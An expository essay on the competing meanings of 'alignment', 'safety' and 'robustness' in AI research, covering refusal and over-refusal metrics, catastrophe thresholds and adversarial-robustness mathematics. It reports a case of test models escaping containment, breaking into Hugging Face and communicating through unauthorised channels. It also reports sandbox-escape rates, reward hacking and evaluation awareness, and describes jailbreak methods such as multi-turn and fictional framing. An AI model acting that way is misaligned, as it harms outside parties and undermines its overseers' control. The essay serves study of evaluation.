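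| Social judiciousness | Effects in use with a standard for society | It describes people of every skin colour equally well |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of a future, very capable system with aims that do not lead to takeover | No test of a present-day model could show this directly |

A paper's experiments usually show which sense of "alignment" it uses. Retrieval scores suggest the shared vector space, and refusals suggest one of the later rows. Someone who reads only the abstract may mistake a gain in caption retrieval for evidence about whether AI will do what people want, or the reverse. Evidence for the last row would have to be indirect, such as the preferences a current model seems to have, and researchers disagree about how much can be learned from it.

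Human feedback is a harder case because the matching sense and the AI sense can both apply to the same experiment. Suppose developers show raters two descriptions of a photograph, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. They want descriptions that match the photograph, but they train the model to match the raters' preferences. Kirk and colleagues mention that raters who receive only a general question may take shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. A model that has learned this preference will write longer descriptions, and may start to mention a spoon that is not in the picture. It then matches the raters better and the photograph worse, yet the developers could truthfully write that they had improved its alignment.

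## Safety as filtering content and safety as preventing catastrophe

Most researchers would accept that "safety" means preventing harm from AI, so its meaning is less disputed than that of "alignment". They disagree about which harms count and how those harms come about. A developer that calls its new model "safer" may mean that it writes fewer insults, is harder to trick, deletes fewer files by accident, or would be less useful to someone building a weapon. A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, and developers test for them in very different ways.

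### The senses in use

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found at least three senses of "AI safety" when they audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. *Content safety* means detecting or refusing harmful text, and they track six kinds: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. *Jailbreak resistance* is a model's ability to keep refusing when someone words a request to get around its training, for example by asking for forbidden instructions as dialogue in a novel. *Agentic safety* concerns whether someone can lead a model that acts through tools, such as email or a bank's software, into fraud, leaking private data or other harmful actions.

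A model that resists one kind of jailbreak can still be vulnerable to another. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deng and others in which a model from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili jailbreak attempts. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the work in 2026, developers had largely blocked attacks that used a single translated prompt, but attacks spread over several messages still drew harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time in languages like Swahili, depending on the model. A developer that tested only single prompts could honestly but mistakenly report that it had fixed the problem.

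That list omits two senses of safety, probably because few language datasets deal with them. *Catastrophe prevention* aims to stop very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI. The *safety engineer's sense* is older than AI. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the field, safety engineers study a system together with the surroundings in which people build and use it. They list the ways it could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and look for changes that reduce the total risk. The harm is unplanned and may not come from any single part. For example, a hospital chatbot might give the right dose in micrograms, but the ward's screen cuts off the unit and a nurse reads the number as milligrams. The patient would get a thousand times the right dose, even though the chatbot would pass every test of its text.

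The Swahili part of the audit shows how a shared label could mislead. In 2025 an international network of government institutes tested how AI agents handle fraud and sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. Kenya's institute contributed the Swahili part, which native speakers reviewed. Onuoha and colleagues considered the work serious, but none of the harms it tested fell into their six categories. Someone who heard that a national institute had run a safety test in Swahili might conclude that Swahili safety was taken care of, even though the test didn't cover hate speech, self-harm or jailbreaks. That would be a clear jingle fallacy, though Onuoha and colleagues describe it only as a possible mistake and don't report anyone making it.

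Commercial trackers put even more under one heading. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, launched a "Frontier Hazard Tracker" with 17 benchmarks covering help with chemical and biological weapons, malicious instructions hidden in web pages, content safety, bias, and *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. By Gray Swan's figures, the best models hack between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. The figures are useful as long as they stay separate. To say which model is "safest", someone has to decide how to weigh reward hacking against hate speech, and no measurement can settle that.

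### How developers score content safety

A content-safety test starts with a list of hazard categories and a set of prompts for each. The developer runs the model on the prompts, and a grader, often a second model called a *classifier* that sorts text into categories, labels each response as harmful or harmless. People often call the result a refusal rate because a refusal is the simplest harmless response, but a model can also answer harmlessly without refusing.

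Developers usually add prompts that look harmful and aren't, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is a question about stopping a computer program. This gives two numbers:

$$\text{harmless-response rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that get a harmless response}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts that the model refuses}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

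On a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, a model that responds harmlessly to 190 of the harmful prompts and refuses 6 of the harmless ones has a harmless response rate of 95% and an over-refusal rate of 3%. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, which is the best possible score on the first measure and the worst on the second. Anthropic therefore reports both rates together in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks). Even the two rates together can mislead, because a model that answered every prompt with gibberish would score a perfect 100% and 0%.

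The grader's mistakes affect the score. In one Hausa benchmark that Onuoha and colleagues audited, the automatic judge agreed with human judges only 69.4% of the time. If its errors were equally common on harmful and harmless responses, a model that responded harmlessly 90% of the time would score about 66%, since $0.9 \times 0.694 + 0.1 \times 0.306 \approx 0.66$. Human judges also sometimes disagree with each other. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.75 for one set of Hausa tweets, but 0.13 for Kenyan passages that local fact-checkers sorted into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the fact-checkers, which seems right because the project recruited the fact-checkers carefully.

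A single figure also averages over languages and hazards. On another benchmark in the audit, models refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and about 40% in Hausa. The benchmark has only 14 prompts per language, all written by one author, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a 50-point gap is large enough to take seriously. Onuoha and colleagues found no test material for self-harm in Hausa.

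The score also depends on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed this on its own website by changing the system prompt. Without the new instructions, the models would presumably still have the problem.

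In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic also gives an example of how refusal rates alone can mislead: a model that declines every question about suicide scores well on the test but fails a user in crisis. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic wants developers to test longer conversations, because a user may get harmful information by gradually changing the context.

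### How developers judge a catastrophe threshold

Developers can't measure the risk of catastrophe by counting failures and reporting a rate. Large developers instead publish a *risk framework*, which lists dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. The thresholds in these frameworks depend on what a model could do, or help someone do, not on whether it usually refuses.

Anthropic, for example, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

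*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of reaching the same verdict for the next version in November. Participants worked with the model on research tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a small variation on existing work was.

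These are serious measurements, but concluding "not CB-2" from them takes judgement. The participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, and in a way the graders were guessing too. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but the verdict didn't change. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic doesn't state what higher number would have changed it. He disagrees with another verdict, that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI made such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, though with a somewhat different model.

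A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. The same blogger's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. So "safe to release" here describes the model together with its safeguards, and means that the safeguards are adequate for the danger.

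The danger that a model might act against people on its own is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It states its conclusion in words such as "low" because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

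### Both kinds of safety in one model

Anthropic's September card reports both kinds of result. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. On its standard safety tests, which cover its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, results were "mixed" compared with the previous model. Whether Mythos 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5 therefore depends on which of these results is meant.

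More figures are available for the November release, in which Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and goes mainly to organisations Anthropic has approved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the figures in the first two rows below. Those in the last two rows come from the system card as Mowshowitz quotes it.

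| What Anthropic measured | Result | Earlier model | Which direction is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that Fable's filters block | About 55% fewer | Fable 5.1 | Depends on whether the requests were harmless |
| Use of files or passwords outside a weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | Mythos 5.1: 21% | Lower |
| Days needed to reproduce the research reports without the model | 15 | Opus 5.5: 8.4 | Lower |
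| Best feasibility score for a report | 3 out of 10 at most | (none given) | Lower |

By these figures, the model was much less likely than its predecessor to leave its *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that keeps a program away from other systems, but more useful to someone planning dangerous research. The phrase "the safety of Mythos 5.2" could refer to either result.

Fable 5's filters use the method of content safety to prevent catastrophe. They block text, as a hate-speech filter does, but they look for cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Fable 5 a model "made safe for general use" by such safeguards, which activated in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The two senses of safety therefore differ more in which harms matter and how much failure is tolerable than in technique.

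### What a refusal rate misses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also communicated with each other through unauthorised channels. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes most of the incident to an unreleased internal research model.

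A refusal test gives a model a harmful request and grades the reply. Nobody had asked these models to attack Hugging Face. The request was legitimate, and refusing it would have spoiled the evaluation. The harm came from how the models carried it out, over many steps and in systems outside the task. A model could therefore refuse every harmful prompt in a content-safety test and still do what these did. These models also ran with reduced safeguards, so a score for the public version describes a different configuration.

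OpenAI had other evidence it could have used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months earlier. Outsiders can say less about that period because, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

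Tests like Anthropic's weakened sandbox come closer to what went wrong. In most of its more than 1,800 scenarios, a model could succeed only by escaping, so the right result was an honest failure. The test's weakness is that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

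Not all developers file such tests under safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, lists "Safe Completions" under "Model Safety", jailbreaks under "Robustness", and "Obeying Restrictions" under "Alignment". OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test called "Agentic Safe Completions". Someone searching these cards for the kind of failure that reached Hugging Face would do better to look under "Alignment" than under "Safe Completions".

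### Safety and security

Some researchers want to use "safety" only for preventing accidents and "security" for protecting against deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes and AI security as withstanding *intentional* attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure against a hacker, and a medical system may be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased.

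They argue that the two need different tools, and illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. To detect accidental errors, Alice can send a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. For example, she might send the amount 120 with the sum of its digits, 3. If noise on the line turns 120 into 170, Bob gets a digit sum of 8 and knows that something is wrong. But if Eve knows how the checksum is calculated, she can change the amount to 920 and send a new sum, 11, and Bob notices nothing. To detect deliberate changes, Alice must calculate the number with a secret key that only she and Bob have.

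A content-safety score from ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user who keeps rewording a request until one version works. Under the definitions Lin and colleagues propose, a jailbreak is a security problem, while Onuoha and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks as one sense of safety. Sources also differ on whether safety includes misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early agenda, was about accidents and treated security as a separate field. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 includes malicious use.

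The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify under a definition based on intent. For Hugging Face it was a break-in, which is a security problem, but for OpenAI it was an accident, since nobody there meant it to happen. The adversaries Lin and colleagues list are all human: hackers, criminals, states and insiders. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That fits Lin and colleagues' remark that a failure of one kind can cause the other, but in this case the misaligned system was itself the attacker.

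### How "AI safety" became a broad label

David Krueger, who traces the term "alignment" to concerns about existential risk, gives a similar history of "AI safety". In his view, people worried about human extinction adopted the label around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. This worked, but it also let researchers with no interest in extinction call themselves AI safety researchers, and some of the original group responded by popularising "AI existential safety".

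According to Krueger, "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" by 2021 as the usual name for technical work on extinction risk. A researcher recently told him, "I do alignment", and none of the crazy safety stuff, and Krueger thinks the researcher might have said the reverse five years earlier. He thinks "AI safety" has since become shorthand for existential safety again, though it still covers much else. He also thinks the term's broad scope made it easy for politicians and companies to dismiss safety as a partisan cause, which led to some rebranding as "AI security".

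This is one participant's recollection, and the motive he gives for the 2015 change is his own interpretation. His dates fit the texts, since the 2016 paper is about accidents in general. Lin and colleagues also trace early AI safety to worries, from the mid-2000s on, about machines more capable than people. If Krueger is right, "safety" was first broadened deliberately, unlike "reinforcement learning", whose meaning widened gradually.

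### Whether researchers mean what they say by it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people profess the broad definition of AI safety but apply the catastrophic one. As examples of the broad definition, they cite *Concrete Problems*, which addresses unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, and a similar definition from a policy research centre at Georgetown University. As evidence that people apply the catastrophic one, they cite a 2024 study of the AI safety community, which found that its members are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and a paper by Dalrymple and others that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival. Wikipedia combines the two definitions, starting with accidents and misuse and then adding that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

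This evidence supports a weaker claim than theirs. Most of it consists of definitions by different people, so it may only show that some researchers define the field broadly and others narrowly. The Wikipedia entry comes closest to stating one concept and applying another, but "particularly concerned" indicates emphasis and is compatible with a broad definition. Their reading of Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, is also disputable. He writes about "AGI safety", meaning the safety of machines that match or exceed people in all areas. They take this as his name for the whole field, but he might be naming only part of it. The 2024 study is their best evidence, since it looked at the community itself.

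They also argue that the broad concept is better. It explains why work on whether machines would seek power belongs in the same field as work on detecting unusual inputs, since both aim to prevent harm. Defining safety as preventing catastrophe would leave out much of what the field does, because experiments on human feedback or interpretability mostly concern existing models. Some of the harms also share a cause. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in their training data.

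They also make a practical argument. If "safety" means preventing catastrophe, two research groups could run nearly identical experiments and only the group that added a paragraph about future systems would count as doing safety research. A company could also talk about safety while resisting rules about harms that already occur. They respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that it would fund work on them whenever that work prevents the most harm, though they suspect such work often won't.

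The comparison is a little unfair, because the broad scenario is defined as one in which people choose projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, so no restriction can do better. Real funders find it easier to count biased hiring decisions than to estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic, and might favour the harms they can count. A separate field for catastrophes could be a sensible correction.

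The strongest reply to them is that different harms need different methods. With insults or biased answers, a developer can release a model, watch how often it fails and improve it. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of bad requests. A million requests for insults would then produce about 1,000 insults, which is unpleasant but bearable. If the requests are for a workable pathogen recipe, a single success may be too many. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, has a $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. Preventing this requires capability tests, vetted access and secure storage of the model, which the developer has to put in place before the first failure. Lin and colleagues' distinction between safety and security supports this reply, because someone who is good at measuring average error may be poor at thinking like an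 attacker.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept all of this and keep their definition. They object to defining AI safety by the methods of engineering because that would exclude useful theoretical and policy work. Medicine, similarly, is one field although surgeons and epidemiologists work quite differently. The reply is a stronger objection to their recommendation that companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A joint team makes sense for cleaning training data, where hate speech and bomb-making instructions come from the same source. It makes less sense for deciding whether a model has reached CB-2, which requires people who know how hard it is to make a pathogen.

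## Robustness to noise and robustness in the worst case

Almost everyone who calls a machine learning model "robust" means that it keeps working when conditions change. They disagree about which changes count, and about whether to measure the model's average performance across those changes or its performance under the worst one. The choice of measure matters because a model can perform almost perfectly on average and still fail on every input when the worst change is chosen for each.

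### Three definitions

Let $f$ be a classifier, a model that gives each input $x$ a label, and let $y$ be the correct label. Ordinary examples come from a distribution $D$.

*Corruption robustness* is an average. A researcher picks a collection $C$ of disturbances, such as blur, fog and random noise, with probabilities that roughly match how often each occurs. The error under disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)\Big]$$

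Robustness to noise can be measured by how often a classifier is wrong on a random example with a random disturbance. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich used this definition, stated as accuracy instead of error, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their benchmark has 75 corruptions: 15 types, each at five levels of severity.

*Adversarial robustness* is about the worst case. Its error rate is the share of inputs for which at least one disturbance $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ causes a mistake:

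$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\text{there is a }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\text{ and }f(x+\delta)\neq y\Big)$$

The size of a disturbance usually means either its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the largest change to any single value. A picture with one harmful disturbance among billions of harmless ones counts fully towards the worst-case error rate and hardly at all towards the average error rate.

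*Distributional robustness* considers changes to the whole population of inputs. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of distributions the model might meet, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the worst expected loss over the set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

*Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) traces distributionally robust optimization to a proposal by Scarf in 1958. Suppose a hospital's skin-cancer detector is wrong for 2% of young patients and 10% of old ones. If one patient in ten is old, the error rate is 2.8%. If the hospital expects the share of old patients to be between 10% and 60%, the worst expected error rate occurs at 60%, where it is $0.4\times 2\% + 0.6\times 10\% = 6.8\%$. This calculation takes the worst case over possible patient populations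 but still averages over the patients in each one.

The third definition includes the other two as special cases. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the distribution of corrupted pictures, it gives the average error under corruption. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that results from moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$, it gives the adversarial error rate. Calling a model "distributionally robust" therefore conveys little without specifying $\mathcal{U}$.

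A common choice is the set of all distributions within a given average distance of the observed data. This set includes distributions in which a few inputs have moved a long way and the rest are unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reviews results showing that, for a continuous and bounded loss and $N$ observed data points, some worst distribution has at most $N+1$ distinct points. This makes it more manageable to search for a worst case among infinitely many distributions.

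### Noise and attack on a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and decides by the sign of the total $w\cdot x+b$. The inputs for which the total is zero form a flat boundary, and an input's distance from it is

$$r=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

With weights $w=(3, 4)$, $b=-5$ and the input (2, 1), the total is 5 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the input is a distance of 1 from the boundary.

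Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value. Only the component of the noise along $w$ can move the input across the boundary. That component is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many input values there are. So the probability that the noise flips the answer is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

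CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels per picture with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose a picture is at distance $r=0.5$ from the boundary and we add noise with $\sigma=0.1$. The noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$, more than ten times the distance to the boundary, yet it flips the answer with probability $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million. An attacker who knows the weights can push the picture straight towards the boundary, and a disturbance just over 0.5 long then flips the answer every time.

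The noise is harmless because it spreads over 3,072 directions, and only one of them matters. Its component in that direction is typically about 0.1, a fifth of the amount that would do harm. The attacker puts the whole disturbance into that direction.

Someone could easily miss this in testing. If they made 1,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 such pictures, they would expect 0.3 flipped answers in the million trials, and about three times out of four they would see none. But an attacker allowed disturbances of length 0.51 would succeed on all 1,000 pictures.

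### How the gap grows with dimension

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but they behave similarly to classifiers that do. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that most networks in use withstand random noise unless it is very strong, but an attacker can find a tiny harmful disturbance for virtually any input.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already separated the two kinds of robustness mathematically for simple classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries. They found that an input has to move about $\sqrt{d}\cdot r$ in a random direction before its label changes, where $d$ is the number of input values and $r$ is still the distance to the nearest change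 of label. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10 pictures and about 400 for the larger ImageNet pictures.

The theorem assumes that the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby class is smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. For a single random direction, a ball with a radius of at least $5d$ times the distance $r$ to the boundary must fit at every point. For CIFAR-10, that radius is more than 15,000 times $r$. They could not measure this for real networks, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary and found them close to flat, except where the regions of three or more classes meet.

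The result is also approximate and holds only with high probability. For two classes and a flat boundary, the formula implies that the distance has at least a 70% probability of being between about 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\cdot r$. The upper figure is large because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

The theorem gives tighter bounds for an opponent who can search for the worst disturbance only within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The disturbance they need is then about $\sqrt{d/m}\cdot r$ long. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, this is $10r$, or about 5 for the CIFAR-10 picture above, compared with about 28 in a single random direction and 0.5 with no restriction. Fawzi and colleagues checked this formula on four image classifiers, with $m$ as small as 1% of $d$, and its average error was never more than 10%.

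Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved similar results for other kinds of noise and for boundaries that are flat only near the input. They also describe a case where the gap between noise and the worst case disappears, in which a classifier looks at only one input value and the size of a disturbance is measured by the largest change to any value. The problem is then in effect one-dimensional, because noise in the other values doesn't reduce the noise in that one.

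### Whether the two kinds of error have one cause

Fawzi and colleagues reached the encouraging conclusion that a classifier in many dimensions can withstand random noise even for inputs very close to its boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the same geometry to argue that adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier, should not be surprising.

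They start from the *error set*, all the points that a classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise lands in this set, and adversarial robustness depends on how close the set comes to ordinary inputs. For a linear classifier, either quantity determines the other. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the nearest error is at distance

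$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. In three dimensions the noise is typically 0.17 long, so an error at 0.23 is nothing remarkable. In 3,072 dimensions the noise is 5.5 long, and the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

A classifier with 99% accuracy under heavy noise would do very well on a corruption benchmark. But the formula implies that if a linear classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a picture correctly, some change of size 0.23 to the picture will make it misclassify. To move the nearest error out to 0.5, its developers would have to cut its error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10 million.

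Ford and colleagues then measured real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The distance to the nearest error they could find was roughly what the linear formula predicts from a network's error rate in noise. They concluded that the two groups of researchers were "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways".

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, the median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat.

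However, this theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the original picture. A classifier could be right about every point within 5.7 of a picture and wrong about everything further away. With $\sigma=0.1$, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and most of the others would be less than 0.23 from an error, as the theorem requires. The original picture would still be 5.7 from the nearest error. So the claim that ordinary pictures have nearby errors depends on the measurements, which suggest that real networks are much more like the linear case.

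Ford and colleagues found an exception to their own argument. A handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks withstood small, deliberately chosen disturbances better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. They attributed this to the network's decision boundary not being close to linear. Their argument is mainly about Gaussian noise, and experiments with fog and lower contrast gave different results.

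If they are right about typical networks, the two senses of "robustness" are closely related, but a score for one can't replace a score for the other. Frequent errors in noise are good evidence that an attacker will succeed, but a noise test without errors is only weak evidence that an attacker will fail, because the test would need millions of samples to detect the error rates that matter. A guarantee against every disturbance of length up to 0.5 also doesn't strictly rule out errors in noise of length 5.5.

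### How reviewers define the word

An earlier version of the corruption benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), says that adversarial research had become so popular that authors often used "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness. Speech recognition research put more emphasis on robustness to noise, because street noise and background chatter are everywhere. So in 2018, speech and vision researchers could use the word without qualification and mean different things.

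Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) call robustness "an overloaded term" in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They found researchers using it for accuracy on held-back test data, accuracy on altered inputs, generalisation within or across domains, and resistance to attack. They say only work on attacks had clear formal definitions.

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, reached a similar view after a much wider search. They collected about 100,000 records, selected 560 papers for close analysis, summarised 380, and judged robustness "ill-defined". Even "performance", which a robust model is supposed to maintain, could mean accuracy, running time or robustness itself.

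Their own attempt to fix the definition shows how hard this is. They define robustness in general as insensitivity to miscalculated *parameters*, the numbers inside the model, but then divide it into robustness to attacks and robustness to natural disturbances, which both concern changes to the *inputs*.

The two reviews also differ on whether the same example involves a change in distribution. Suppose a model that recognises street signs is trained in one country on pictures that happen to include no snow. For Drenkow and colleagues, a snowy photograph from the same country is a rare sample from an unchanged distribution, and a distribution shift would be, for example, a move to a country with different signs. For Tocchetti and colleagues, natural disturbances such as snow create a difference between the training and test distributions, which they note other authors call distribution shift.

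Researchers also disagree about whether a robust model has to be accurate. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues' (2023) *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* defines robustness as consistency between training and test performance, so a model that does very badly on both can be robust. It also calls a shift in the mix of subgroups the "Alignment Problem", which is another sense of that word. In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) go further and say that a classifier that gives the same answer to everything is always maximally robust. Such a classifier, for example one that calls every sign a stop sign, would score very badly under the corruption definition.

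Tibo and colleagues thought that apparent disagreements about whether robustness conflicts with accuracy came mostly from different definitions of robustness, and they built a framework to separate them. For each input, they calculate the probability that a random disturbance from a chosen distribution leaves the answer unchanged. Averaging this probability over all inputs measures average robustness, while counting only the inputs for which it is exactly 1 measures worst-case robustness.

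For the linear classifier, average-case and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. If a picture is 0.5 from the boundary, a random point within 0.6 of the picture has a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ of lying across the boundary. The picture therefore gets an almost perfect score on average but zero in the worst case, because some points within 0.6 do lie across the boundary.

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, a 2026 study by Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, defines a robust model as one that keeps making reliable predictions under specified changes to its inputs. It distinguishes *adversarial* robustness, which concerns changes that someone makes to mislead the model, from *non-adversarial* robustness, which concerns other changes, such as sensor noise, image compression, weather and gradual change over time. According to the study, distribution shift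 can occur in both.

This distinction differs from the one between average and worst case, though it is a sensible way to sort software tools. An engineer with no hostile intent may want to know the worst lighting a camera could meet, and an attacker may simply add random noise. Writers who use "adversarial" should therefore specify whether they mean a malicious source or a worst-case calculation.

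### Robustness of language models

Small changes to a chatbot's text input can change the right answer. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters but need opposite answers. A limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change is therefore of little use here. Researchers instead need a set of rewordings that don't change the correct response, and can then apply the first two definitions to that set.

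Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly in 98 of 100 rewordings. Its average error is 2%, which is good if patients don't choose their wording deliberately. In the worst-case sense, the model fails on that question, because a person who wants a wrong answer can use one of the two wordings that produce it.

The jailbreak tests that OpenAI lists under "Robustness" look for the worst case among rewordings of a harmful request, but no tester can try every wording. A reported success rate for attacks is therefore a minimum, and it depends on how hard the testers tried. If one model scores better than another, it may only have faced weaker attacks.

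Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness. Most focus on evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a trained model, and support for large language models is more limited. Only five tools were still active in January 2026, which the researchers defined as having a code change in the previous 180 days.

### Keeping the intended goal

The AI safety community also uses "robustness" to mean that a system keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended in new situations. Ordinary robustness scores don't measure this, because they record only how often a system fails, not what it was doing when it failed.

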